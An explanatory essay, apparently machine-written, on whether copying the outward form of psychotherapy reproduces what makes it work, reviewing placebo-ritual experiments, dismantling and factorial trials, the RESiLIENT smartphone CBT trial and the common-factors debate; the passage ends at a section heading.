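# Does imitating the form of an expert practice capture what makes it work?

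## What is the difference between the form of a practice and the part that works?

Psychotherapy, tutoring and mathematical reasoning are practices, or skilled activities done to achieve a result. The form of a practice is the set of features an observer could record, such as its words, steps, moves, tone and setting. Some of those features produce the result, and others may have no effect. Psychotherapy researchers have argued since the 1930s about which features of their treatments produce the result. That argument has recently become relevant to AI, because anyone can now instruct a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to act as a therapist, and it will reproduce much of the form in seconds.

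### One session and three imitators

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour, a depressed client might tell her therapist that a friend has ignored her message for four days, so the friend must despise her. The therapist asks what else could explain the silence. The client remembers that the friend has just started night shifts. They agree that she will ring the friend before the next session and write down what happens. She rings, and the friend is glad to hear from her. Over the following weeks, she becomes less sure that people despise her, and her mood lifts.

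One imitator is a recording that plays the therapist's sentences, word for word, to the next client. Another is a trainee who has learned the pattern of moves (find the thought, ask for other explanations, set a test) and goes through it in her own words with every client. A third is a coach who never discusses thoughts. He gets the client to join a choir, where people turn out to be pleased to see her, and her belief weakens too.

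The recording and the trainee both copy form, though the trainee copies it more deeply. The recording fails as soon as the next client has a different problem, such as an eviction notice. The trainee may do a lot of good before she meets a client whose friend really has dropped him and invites him to doubt a thought that is true. The coach copies almost none of the form but reproduces the *mechanism of change*, the process in the client through which the treatment has its effect. If this explanation is right, that process here is the fading of a belief.

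The *active ingredient* of a practice lies between its form and its mechanism. It is a feature whose removal, with all else held fixed, makes the result worse. In the story, it is probably checking a belief against what actually happens, and a phone call and a choir are two ways of doing that. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, likewise place active ingredients at a higher level than the techniques and conversational style an observer sees. Their definition requires only that people believe a component has a remedying function, which is weaker than a removal test. *Anxiety and depression in young people*, a research programme run by the British health charity Wellcome, has a stricter definition, under which an active ingredient must drive the clinical effect, be clearly defined and connect to a hypothesised mechanism. Its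 more than forty candidates include facing one's fears, antidepressants, cash transfers and urban green space, so an active ingredient need not be something a therapist does.

The coach example has real counterparts, such as behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that increases a client's rewarding activities without arguing over their thoughts. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* says it is entirely possible that behavioural activation and CBT both work by changing negative thinking, but notes a lack of studies that measure the relevant changes carefully enough to tell.

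### Looking right, helping, and helping for the same reason

People who worry about imitation tend to treat three questions as one: whether the copy looks right, whether it helps, and whether it helps for the same reason as the original.

We can ask whether a copy helps for the same reason as the original only if the copy helps. Apart from that, whether it looks right, whether it helps, and why it helps can vary quite independently. The recording looks right, down to the last word, but does nothing for the client with the eviction notice. The coach doesn't look like someone doing CBT, yet he helps, perhaps for the same reason CBT does. Sham acupuncture, in which the needle slides up into its handle without piercing the skin, looks right to most patients, and many of them improve for reasons that cannot include a needle in the skin.

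Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Observers can judge whether a session looks like therapy, but learning whether it helps requires a trial, and learning why it helps is much harder. Kazdin (2009), in *Understanding how and why psychotherapy leads to change*, points out that a trial comparing treatment with no treatment can show that the treatment caused the improvement without showing how. He compares this to smoking, which researchers knew caused lung cancer before they knew how. They identified the mechanism when they found that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in the smoke, causes mutations at the same places in a gene that are damaged in lung cancer cells.

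Psychotherapy has very little of that kind. Kazdin separates a mechanism from a *mediator*, a variable that statistically accounts for the link between treatment and outcome but may only be a proxy for something else. One of his requirements for either is that the proposed cause change before the symptoms do. In cognitive therapy for depression, clients often improve without any change in their thinking, or before the therapist has started to work on it, which counts against the story about the friend on night shifts. Kazdin concludes that changed thinking, as the therapy's founders conceived it, is not necessary for getting better.

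The best-known dispute over why therapy works is about whether specific or common factors are responsible. *Specific factors* belong to one kind of therapy, such as challenging distorted beliefs in CBT. *Common factors* are shared by most therapies, such as a trusting relationship, a believable explanation of the trouble and the hope of improvement. In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig questioned whether the factors alleged to operate in a therapy are the ones that actually do (quoted in *Psychotherapy*, an article on therapy and meaning). He suspected that different therapies had similar results because of what they had in common. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) reviewed the evidence since then in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* and concluded that no factor of either kind has yet been empirically validated as a working mechanism. It is therefore hard to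 tell whether a copy of a therapy works for the same reason as the original, because nobody has established why the original works.

### When the form is itself an ingredient

The form of a practice may be part of what makes it work. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, the psychiatrist Jerome Frank proposed in the 1960s that the shared working elements of therapies included structured procedures or rituals and a healing setting, both of which are matters of form. Experiments are needed to show whether they have any effect.

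Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008), in *Components of placebo effect*, ran an experiment on 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome. One group went on a waiting list. A second had sham acupuncture twice a week from a practitioner who spent under five minutes on introductions and explained that the study did not allow conversation. The third had the same sham acupuncture from a practitioner who first spent 45 minutes asking questions, listening attentively, showing sympathy and expressing confidence in the treatment.

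The researchers assigned patients to groups at random. This *randomisation* makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what is done to them. Differences can still arise by chance, and here the patients who got the brisk version started with milder symptoms, so the analysis had to adjust for that. A *control group* goes without the thing being tested. The waiting list shows how patients change because of the natural course of the illness, the attention of being assessed, and the tendency of people who enrol at a bad moment to drift back towards their usual state. An *active control* group gets some other plausible activity instead of only waiting. The brisk sham treatment is the active control for measuring what the warmth added.

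After three weeks, 28% of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those given the brisk ritual and 62% of those given the warm one. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, the groups' average ratings were 3.8, 4.3 and 5.0, in the same order.

To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. This gives an *effect size*, written *d* or SMD (standardised mean difference). The standard deviations in the two sham groups were 1.4 and 1.3, or about 1.35 combined, so for the added warmth

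*d* = (5.0 − 4.3) / 1.35 ≈ 0.5.

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 puts the average patient in the better group ahead of roughly 70% of the other group. When the same warm treatment is compared with the waiting list, the difference is 1.2 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.16, so *d* is about 1.0. The effect size doubles even though the treatment is the same, so it means little unless the reader knows what the control group was doing.

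This trial is especially relevant to imitation because the warmth was scripted. The practitioners learned it over 20 hours from a manual, a video of model sessions and role play. The script called for sympathetic remarks about how difficult the illness must be, and for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence. Raters who checked a sample of the tapes judged that 97% of sessions kept to the protocol. Acupuncturists performed the form of a caring consultation on instruction, and patients felt better. But the warm version also took far longer, so the effect of kindness can't be separated from the effects of time, attention and raised expectations, and patients reported every outcome themselves. The brisk version beat the waiting list on only two of the four measures. The performers were also experienced human practitioners, who may well have meant what they said.

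Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues (2019), in *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale*, varied two such features independently. They showed healthy student volunteers a silent video of pulsing green and yellow circles. Some heard an invented psychological theory about why the video would help them, involving emotional schemata and the colour green. Others heard that they were in the control condition. The experimenter also acted either friendly and empathetic or neutral. In the largest experiment, with 258 people across the four combinations, perceived stress a week after the last session had fallen only among those who got both the theory and the friendly experimenter (*d* = 0.40, which here measures change within the group and so isn't comparable with the acupuncture figures). Neither had a detectable effect alone. In an earlier experiment, however, the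 theory from a neutral experimenter was enough to make students calmer straight after the video. Still, the larger experiment suggests that credit can't always be divided between ingredients in percentages, because if two ingredients work only together, removing either one removes the whole benefit.

*When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) reports an experiment in which 164 volunteers had a skin prick that raised an itchy bump, followed by an inert cream. The provider told some of them that the cream would shrink the reaction and others that it would make it worse. What she said changed the size of the bump when she seemed both competent (proper white coat, tidy room, confident speech) and warm (eye contact, use of the volunteer's name, a closer seat), but not when she seemed neither. Because the bump was physically measured, politeness is a less likely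 explanation than it would be for questionnaire answers. But the white coat was combined with the tidy room and confident speech, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the coat itself mattered.

Studies that isolate the effect of the white coat have mostly measured how people perceive the doctor. In *The Effect of an Orthopaedic Surgeon's Attire on Patient Perceptions*, respondents rated surgeons in white coats as more competent and more likely to get a good surgical outcome. *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence* varied the coat and body language separately, and found that empathic body language raised ratings of both warmth and competence whether or not the doctor wore the coat. In *Effect of physician attire on patient perceptions of empathy in Japan*, seven family doctors alternated weeks in a white coat with weeks in casual clothes, and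 their 632 patients perceived about the same empathy overall. The coat may still help patients get better, but these ratings cannot show whether it does.

Theory cannot settle which part of a practice works either. Blease (2018), in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, describes the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's distinction between a treatment's *characteristic* features, which a given theory credits with the effect, and its *incidental* ones. For the antibiotic amoxicillin, the drug itself is characteristic, while the pill's colour and price are incidental. Because the labels depend on the theory, an incidental feature may still have an effect. Blease adds that most schools of therapy regard the factors they share as integral to treatment, so it is a mistake to class a good relationship between therapist and patient as incidental. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* makes the stronger objection that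 it no longer makes sense to call a patient's expectations and past learning incidental, because researchers now know that they shape the response.

### The bamboo airfield

The familiar example of failed imitation comes from *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1974 commencement address at Caltech. Feynman (1974) described South Sea islanders who had watched cargo planes land during the war and wanted them to return. They laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with wooden pieces on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no airplanes landed. He was criticizing educational and psychological research that follows the outward rules of science without its honesty, and he counted the efficacy of psychotherapy among the subjects nobody knows anything about.

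Feynman's cargo cult image is persuasive because his listeners already knew how airports work, so they could see at once that wooden headphones carry no signal. Nobody understands psychotherapy that well, and the question there is which parts have an effect. By the removal test, a runway is an active ingredient, because planes stop landing at a working airport if its runway is dug up. The islanders had a runway but lacked everything else it needs to work, including pilots with a reason to land there.

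Later in the same address, Feynman told a story that is a better guide to the problem. In 1937 an experimenter named Young wanted rats in a long corridor to go to the third door along from wherever he released them. They kept going to the door where the food had been last time, so he tried to find out how they recognised it. He made the doors look alike, then changed the smell after each run, then covered the corridor so that the rats could not steer by the laboratory lights, but they still recognised the door. He finally fooled them by setting the corridor in sand, which changed the sound of the floor under their feet.

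As Feynman tells it, once Young had all his precautions in place, relaxing any one of them let the rats find the door again. The look of the doors therefore mattered, even though Young's first attempt, which changed only that, had made no difference. Each clue was enough alone, so removing one at a time had no visible effect. Young's clues could replace each other, unlike the ingredients in Gaab and colleagues' largest experiment, which worked only together. A therapy might contain both kinds of component, so if a trial removes one and finds no loss, that component may do nothing, or something else in the treatment may be making up for its absence.

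## Which parts of psychotherapy can be removed without loss?

Since the 1960s, researchers have applied the removal test to psychotherapy by giving some patients a full treatment and others the same treatment with one component missing. Patients usually do about as well either way. But most of these trials were too small to detect the loss of one useful component among several, so they are weak evidence for the conclusion some psychologists have drawn, that the components do not matter. A much larger recent trial suggests that several components of CBT each help a little, and that how much dropping one matters depends on what else the patient gets.

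### Removing, adding and combining

A *dismantling study* is a randomised trial that compares a full treatment with the same treatment minus a component. If patients do worse without the component, it contributes something that the rest of the treatment does not. An *additive study* compares an existing treatment with the same treatment plus a component. Both designs make the same comparison, but usually for different reasons. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013) point out in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* that researchers often dismantle a treatment because they suspect that part of it is superfluous, and rarely add a component unless they expect it to help.

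Neither design can show that a component is sufficient, because nobody receives it alone. A null result also provides little evidence about what did help the patients, since both groups received a working treatment. Bell and colleagues give the example of a study in which chemotherapy plus radiation works no better than either alone. That result would not mean that cancer treatment works because of nonspecific factors such as hope or attention.

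A *factorial trial* can answer more questions at once. In the simplest version, known as 2 × 2, researchers assign people at random to four groups, which get component A, component B, both or neither. Comparing A with neither shows whether A does any good alone. Comparing both with B shows whether A adds anything for people who already have B, which is what a dismantling study measures. The *main effect* of A is the average of these two differences, and the *interaction* is the gap between them:

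main effect of A = ½ × [(A − neither) + (both − B)]

interaction = (both − B) − (A − neither)

If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. If it is positive, the components work better together, as the theory and the friendly experimenter did in Gaab and colleagues' largest experiment. A negative, or *antagonistic*, interaction means each component does less when the other is present. Young's rats are the extreme case, since any one clue was enough for them.

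### The trial that took cognitive therapy apart

In 1996 Neil Jacobson and his colleagues published the best-known dismantling study, on cognitive therapy for depression. *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) describes how they divided the therapy into three parts. The first was behavioural activation. In the second, the client learns to cope with depressing events and the automatic thoughts that accompany them. In the third, therapist and client try to change the core beliefs, or *schemas*, that make the client prone to depression. In his treatment manual, Aaron Beck, who founded cognitive therapy, credited clients' improvement to this work on core beliefs.

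Jacobson's team randomly assigned depressed patients to behavioural activation alone, to behavioural activation plus the work on automatic thoughts, or to the complete therapy. The three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and at follow-up, whereas patients who got the complete therapy should have done best if Beck's explanation was right.

Bell and colleagues report that 49 patients completed the full therapy, and 42 and 55 completed the two reduced versions. On average, patients in the full therapy did very slightly worse than the others, by *d* = 0.06 at the end of treatment and 0.02 at the follow-up closest to six months. The trial helped to revive interest in behavioural treatments that leave out the cognitive work altogether.

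The trial undermined Beck's account of why his therapy works, but it did not show that the cognitive work is useless. The difference between the full therapy and the reduced versions had a standard error of 0.20, which measures how much it is likely to vary by chance. That gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, of about −0.45 to 0.33. The full therapy could have been worse than the reduced versions by almost half a standard deviation, or better by a third. Estimates of the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients are around 0.24, so the trial could not rule out that removing the cognitive work causes a loss patients would care about.

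### Why "no significant difference" can mean very little

Suppose dropping a component worsens patients' outcomes by *d* = 0.2. We can work out how many people a trial needs to detect that loss.

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(2/*n*). By convention, researchers call a difference *significant* if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in only 5% of trials of a component that does nothing. For 80% of trials to pass that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. So

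0.2 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × (2.80 / 0.2)² = 392.

The trial needs about 390 people in each group, or 780 in all, to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The number needed is proportional to 1/*d*², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

Jacobson's trial had about 50 people in each group, which gave it roughly a one in six chance of detecting a true loss of *d* = 0.2. Yet it was larger than most trials of its kind are likely to be, since the 66 component studies that Bell and colleagues collected averaged 23 people per group. A trial of that average size has an 80% chance of detecting a single component's effect only if the effect is at least *d* = 0.84, whereas whole treatments beat placebos by only about 0.48.

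With 23 people per group, about 95 in every 100 trials would find no significant difference if the component were useless, and about 90 would find none if it had an effect size of 0.2. A null result from one such trial therefore gives almost no reason to believe that the component is useless.

### Pooling the small trials

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many trials, which can make up for small samples. Ahn and Wampold combined 27 comparisons from 20 studies published in four psychology journals between 1990 and 1999. On average, patients who received more components did slightly worse (*d* = −0.20, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.15). Ahn and Wampold concluded that specific ingredients do not cause the benefits of therapy, and credited the factors that therapies share.

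One objection is that an average over many different components can hide a few that work among many that don't. Ahn and Wampold replied that the results varied no more from study to study than chance would produce, which suggested that the components were not a mix of useful and useless ones. They also acknowledged that this check can be weak when the studies are small. These studies had so few patients that useful and useless components could easily have produced similar results.

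Bell and colleagues collected 66 studies from 1980 to 2010, with 3,244 participants, and analysed the two designs separately. They also separated measures of the problem under treatment from more general measures. The results for the problem under treatment were as follows.

| Design | Advantage of the fuller treatment at the end (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Advantage at follow-up (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
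| Dismantling | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Additive | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 0.28 |

The follow-up effect size for additive studies falls to 0.24 without one extreme result. By the authors' conversion, that is like raising the share of patients who do well from 44% to 56%. The advantage at the end of treatment was about the same whether or not the researchers had added sessions to fit the component in, so extra therapy time does not seem to explain it. Patients who got the extra component also kept improving after therapy ended, while the others stayed about the same. But Wampold and two colleagues later re-analysed the data with methods designed for repeated measurements and could not reproduce the long-term effect.

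The dismantling result is harder to attribute to small samples. The pooled trials are precise enough to make an average loss much above 0.12 unlikely. But that average depends on what researchers chose to remove. Ten of the thirty dismantling studies tested eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a therapy in which patients move their eyes from side to side while recalling a trauma, and researchers seem to have designed many of those to show that the eye movements do nothing. The other twenty studies also averaged 0.01, so EMDR alone does not explain the result. Still, researchers rarely remove the part of a treatment they believe in most. Additive studies can have the opposite bias, because researchers usually hope their new component will work.

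The order of a therapy's components also affects which ones seem to work. Bell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lynn Rehm's point that patients often improve most in the early weeks of therapy. As a result, whatever the therapist does first looks effective, and a component that would have come later looks unnecessary.

The evidence on depression alone is thinner. By January 2016, researchers had published sixteen component trials of therapies for adult depression, testing fifteen different components with an average of 26 patients per group. Patients did slightly better with the fuller treatment (0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39), but only one of the trials had a low risk of bias. It was also the only one that could reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.55, and its researchers found that training in emotion regulation improved the results of CBT. Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues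 (2021), in *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, describe dismantling studies in general as typically underpowered and of poor quality. This evidence is too weak to show whether particular components of depression treatment work.

### Five skills on a smartphone

The psychiatrist Toshi Furukawa later led a trial designed to overcome these problems. In *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025), the researchers report on 3,936 adults in Japan with *subthreshold depression*, meaning symptoms too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. They named the trial RESiLIENT. The app taught five skills:

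- behavioural activation, or doing more enjoyable things
- cognitive restructuring, or finding alternatives to negative thoughts
- problem solving, or breaking a problem into steps and choosing a solution
- assertion training, or expressing one's wishes without hurting others
- behaviour therapy for insomnia, which uses sleep records and changes in sleeping habits

The researchers randomly assigned people to twelve groups of about 328. Five groups learned one skill each, and four learned behavioural activation plus one of the other skills. The other three were control groups. One waited six weeks for treatment, one read tips on exercise, nutrition and oral health, and one checked their own symptoms weekly and got encouraging emails but no lessons. The groups that learned skills got the same emails and weekly checks. The main outcome was the change after six weeks on the PHQ-9, a nine-question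 self-report depression scale scored from 0 to 27. The average starting score was 8.1, and 97% of people completed the six-week assessment.

These groups made up four 2 × 2 trials, each combining behavioural activation with one other skill. For example, in the trial with cognitive restructuring, scores fell by 0.65 points among people waiting for treatment, by 2.48 with cognitive restructuring alone, by 2.86 with behavioural activation alone and by 2.82 with both.

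Behavioural activation alone therefore improved scores by 2.21 points more than waiting did, but adding it to cognitive restructuring improved them by only 0.34. Its main effect is the average of these two differences, 1.28 points (*d* = 0.38). Cognitive restructuring alone improved scores by 1.83 points more than waiting did but added nothing to behavioural activation, so its main effect was 0.90 points (*d* = 0.27).

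Cognitive restructuring helps people more than a waiting list does, but people who learn only the other skill in this pair do just as well as those who learn both. Researchers would have missed one of these findings if they had run only a dismantling study or only a comparison with a waiting list.

The researchers found antagonistic interactions in all four trials. They attribute this to other things that come with any skill lesson and may help, including emails, weekly self-checks and the expectation of benefit. People who learn two skills get these extras only once. In the trial with cognitive restructuring, the two skills together fell 1.87 points short of the sum of their separate effects. Their estimates suggest that about 1.2 points of that shortfall come from counting the shared extras, and the effect of leaving the waiting list, twice. The remaining 0.65 points may reflect overlap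 between the skills, although the confidence interval for that part just includes zero.

### The effect shrinks as the control gets stricter

The benefit of each skill also depended heavily on what it was compared with. In the table, larger numbers mean a greater reduction in depression. The main effects come from the 2 × 2 trials, and the next three columns compare people who learned that skill alone with each control group. The last column is an estimate of what the skill itself contributed after 26 weeks.

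| Skill | Main effect | Versus waiting | Versus health tips | Versus self-check | Skill's own effect at week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Problem solving | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Assertion training | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Behaviour therapy for insomnia | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

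The apparent effect of problem solving was about two thirds smaller when it was compared with self-checks instead of waiting. People who learned any of the skills still improved more than the self-check group, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. The self-check group improved by 2.46 points without lessons, compared with 3.46 points for people who learned behavioural activation, the best single skill. About 70% of the improvement seen with behavioural activation also occurred without it.

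But the self-check control may be too strict. Self-checks beat health tips on the depression questionnaire, while health tips were the tougher comparison for anxiety, sleep and wellbeing. The researchers suggest that answering the same questionnaire every week may improve people's scores on it without improving anything else. They also argue that trials meant to confirm a treatment's benefit should stop using waiting lists, which in their data inflated the effect by 0.35 compared with self-checks. The same warning applies to trials of therapy chatbots.

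At week 6, the researchers estimated the nonspecific effect of the emails and self-checks at 0.18, about the same as the effect of learning cognitive restructuring. By week 26 they could no longer detect it, as the estimate was 0.08 in the wrong direction with an interval that included zero. But the effects of the skills had held or grown slightly, and people who had learned two skills were now better off than people who had learned one, by 0.08. Most people were using the app for only one to four minutes a month by then, so the researchers take the lasting benefit as a sign that people had learned the skills and were practising them unaided.

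This is the strongest evidence in the trial that what people learn matters beyond the attention they get while learning it. But it comes from analyses that the researchers added after planning the trial, and the advantage of two skills over one only just reached statistical significance. The nonspecific treatment was also minimal. Nobody had a therapist, so we can't tell from the trial whether the effect of a good relationship with one would fade in the same way.

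The other outcomes are further evidence that the skills differ. Only people who had learned the insomnia skill, alone or with behavioural activation, slept better than people who had read the health tips. If the lessons worked only by giving people hope or something to do, there would be no obvious reason for the sleep lessons to be best for sleep. But none of the skills improved general wellbeing more than the health tips did.

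### Other large studies disagree about the details

An earlier version of the same app produced a very different result. In *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022) randomly switched five components on or off for each student: self-monitoring, behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, assertiveness training and problem solving. This made 32 combinations. After eight weeks, none of the components had made a detectable difference to depression, with estimates ranging from a benefit of 0.04 to a harm of 0.06.

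This null result is not due to a small sample. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, and the confidence intervals make a benefit above 0.16 unlikely for any of the five. Students who received the cognitive restructuring or assertiveness lessons reported getting better at those skills, but their depression improved no more than other students' did.

All the students improved, and all had received an introductory lesson on stress, weekly questionnaires and personalised emails. Sakata and colleagues suggest that these may have helped so much that the skills could add little. They also suggest that five components were too many, since only 61% of the students assigned to all five finished the last one. Many of the students had joined through a website for part-time jobs and may not have cared much about learning the skills, and more than half joined during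 the pandemic, when they had few chances to practise. The researchers found no noteworthy antagonistic interactions, which we would expect if the skills simply duplicated one another. The RESiLIENT trial taught no more than two skills to anyone and included people who received none, which made an effect easier to see, but these differences in design may not explain the whole disagreement.

Researchers can also estimate the effects of individual components from existing trials. In a 2021 study of internet CBT, Furukawa and colleagues did this with a *component network meta-analysis* of 76 trials with about 18,000 participants. They described each treatment and control group as a combination of components from a set of 17. One trial might compare behavioural activation and relaxation with a waiting list, while another might test behavioural activation alone. They assumed that a treatment's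 effect was the sum of its components' effects, which let them estimate how much each component contributed.

Behavioural activation lowered PHQ-9 scores by an estimated 1.83 points (interval 0.80 to 2.90), and nonspecific effects lowered them by 1.41 points. Relaxation seemed to do harm, raising scores by 1.20 points (interval 0.17 to 2.27). Neither cognitive restructuring nor therapeutic guidance from a human had a clear effect. Behaviour therapy for insomnia looked about as good as behavioural activation, but it appeared in only four treatment groups, so the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

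The estimates for behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring agree with the small dismantling trials of depression treatment. According to Furukawa and colleagues, a review of those trials put the benefit of behavioural activation at 0.46 and that of cognitive restructuring at 0.06, though both figures were very uncertain. The finding on relaxation suggests that removing some components may benefit patients. Another possible explanation is that programmes with relaxation tended to include more skills and so left less time for each, but the estimate barely changed when the researchers excluded the programmes with the most skills.

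The main weakness of the method is its assumption that a component adds the same amount whatever else the treatment contains. Furukawa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for interactions, but acknowledged that they may have had too little data to detect them. In the RESiLIENT trial, the assumption failed at week 6, when cognitive restructuring helped people who were given no other skill but added nothing for people who were also given behavioural activation. Averaging over such cases could easily lead researchers to conclude that cognitive restructuring does nothing.

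The evidence therefore best supports the limited claim that a treatment can often lose one part without noticeably worse short-term results, because the remaining parts have many of the same effects. That would explain why Jacobson's patients did as well without the work on their core beliefs. It would not mean that components do not matter, or that work on core beliefs could never help anyone.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary therapy. People in the RESiLIENT trial had mild symptoms and were not in treatment when they joined. They knew what they were receiving and rated their own improvement. The researchers leave open whether the results would hold for major depression, for people outside Japan, or for skills taught by a human therapist.

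The app was more like a recording than a therapist, since everyone who learned a skill got the same lessons and the staff who sent the emails were told not to give therapeutic advice. But it also had worksheets, in which people applied the skill to their own lives. For people with mild depression, fixed lessons and a worksheet were enough to produce a small benefit that was still there after six months.

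## Do the features all therapies share explain the benefit?

Patients often do about as well without a given component of their therapy, and many psychologists think this is because the benefit comes from what all therapies share. They argue that different therapies work about equally well despite using different techniques, so something the therapies have in common probably produces the results. The common features, they say, are a trusting relationship, a believable explanation of the trouble, and hope.

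The claim that therapies get equal results is roughly true of the broad families of therapy, but less true of particular treatments. The rest of the argument is weaker, because equal results can have different causes and therapies share more than those three things. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the warmth themselves. Warmth and confidence seem to help, but nobody has shown that they account for most of psychotherapy's benefit.

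### Everybody has won

When Rosenzweig wrote in 1936, psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and practitioners of a treatment called persuasion therapy could all describe patients they had cured, but their explanations for the cures contradicted one another. Rosenzweig suspected that the treatments shared other causes of recovery, including the therapist's personality, the release of emotion, and a coherent theory, which could help patients make sense of themselves even if it was false.

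Rosenzweig took his motto from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which wet animals run about in all directions to get dry and the Dodo declares that "everybody has won, and all must have prizes." Sanders (2026) points out in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* that Rosenzweig had little data on whether the therapies did equally well. He assumed they did for the sake of argument.

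Lester Luborsky and two colleagues turned the motto into an empirical claim in 1975. They counted how many studies had found one therapy significantly better than another and how many had found no significant difference, and concluded that there was little evidence that any type was better than the others. Psychologists have called this claim the *Dodo bird verdict* ever since. But most of the studies were too small for such a count to mean much. Sanders cites an estimate that studies in clinical psychology miss a small effect about four times out of five.

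Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) produced the most influential test. They included only *bona fide* therapies, meaning ones that trained therapists deliver and that have a recognised psychological basis, so that no treatment was there merely to lose. They then had to decide how to average the results. If therapy A beats therapy B by 0.3, the difference is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on which therapy comes first, and the order is arbitrary. They therefore gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random and measured how widely the differences spread around zero, using a sum of this kind:

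Q = sum of (*d* / standard error)² over all comparisons

If all the therapies are equally good, the measured differences vary only by chance, and Q roughly equals the number of comparisons. A much larger Q means some therapies really differ. Wampold's team found no sign of such differences. Critics replied that most of the trials had compared one kind of CBT with another, so large differences were unlikely.

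### The contextual model

Bruce Wampold also developed the best-known theory of how therapies with different techniques could have similar results. His *contextual model* treats psychotherapy as a form of social healing. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* contrasts it with the *medical model*, in which therapy is a technical intervention that helps patients through its particular procedures.

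In the contextual model, the client first has to trust the therapist enough to begin. People judge whether someone is trustworthy within a tenth of a second, according to a 2015 paper by Wampold excerpted in *Common Factors (Wampold)* (2018). Once the client has that trust, therapy can help through three pathways.

One pathway is the *real relationship*, a caring connection between two people who are genuine with each other. Another is expectation. The therapist explains what is wrong and what will help, and the client starts to believe that things can improve. The last is healthy action, where the treatment gets the client to do something good for her, such as ringing a friend or facing something she fears.

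In this model, a therapist still needs some technique, because the explanation has to lead to something the client can do. In *The Old World*, a commentary written 25 years after his meta-analysis, Wampold says that relating to a patient without a coherent treatment is as deficient as following a manual without relational skills. But he thinks many techniques would work, as long as the client finds them believable. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) also reject the idea that common and unique factors are rivals. They think the two probably work together, though one may sometimes interfere with the other.

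### How equal are the results?

Sanders lists seven meta-analyses since 1997 that compared therapies directly across a range of disorders. In six of them, the researchers concluded that the therapies were not equivalent.

Such conclusions depend heavily on which trials researchers include. In 1991 one team found that short-term psychodynamic therapy, which explores a patient's inner conflicts and relationships, did worse than CBT by *d* = 0.47. Four years later another team put the difference at 0.01. The later team had more trials and left out some that it considered unfair tests. But it could include a rival treatment because the treatment was expected to produce similar results, and that rule would make a tie more likely.

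Sanders did a new meta-analysis of trials published from 1980 to 2021, all in adults with diagnosed disorders. This time, Wampold's random-sign method gave the opposite result, because the differences between treatments varied by more than chance would explain. The average gap between two treatments, ignoring which one did better, was 0.25, just above the 0.24 that Sanders used as the threshold for a difference patients would notice.

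Ignoring the direction exaggerates the gap, however, because chance differences can no longer cancel out. In a trial with 32 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.25. Even if the two treatments are identical, the measured gap will average about 0.20 (0.8 × 0.25). The random-sign test is therefore better evidence of real differences than the average gap is.

Sanders also sorted the treatments into families, such as CBT, psychodynamic and humanistic therapies. CBT did better than the other families by an average of 0.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). This means a randomly chosen CBT patient has about a 54% chance of having done better than a randomly chosen patient who had a different therapy. When Sanders looked only at the size of each difference, ignoring which treatment did better, treatments from different families differed no more than treatments from the same family.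 Particular treatments therefore seem to differ in how well they work, but we can predict very little about how well a treatment works from its family.

The quality of the trials limits how confident we can be in any of these findings. Sanders rated 88% of the trials as having a high risk of bias and fewer than 2% as having a low risk.

Averaging over all disorders can also hide important differences between therapies. Sanders borrows an example from two other psychologists: steroids and antipsychotics might look equally effective if we averaged each drug's results over the conditions doctors prescribe it for, but a doctor who swapped them would harm patients. Gaps between therapies were especially small for depression, which researchers have studied most, and larger for anxiety and trauma. In the RESiLIENT trial, the insomnia lessons improved sleep the most. Still, the type of disorder explained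 little of the variation in Sanders's results.

### Researchers have favourites

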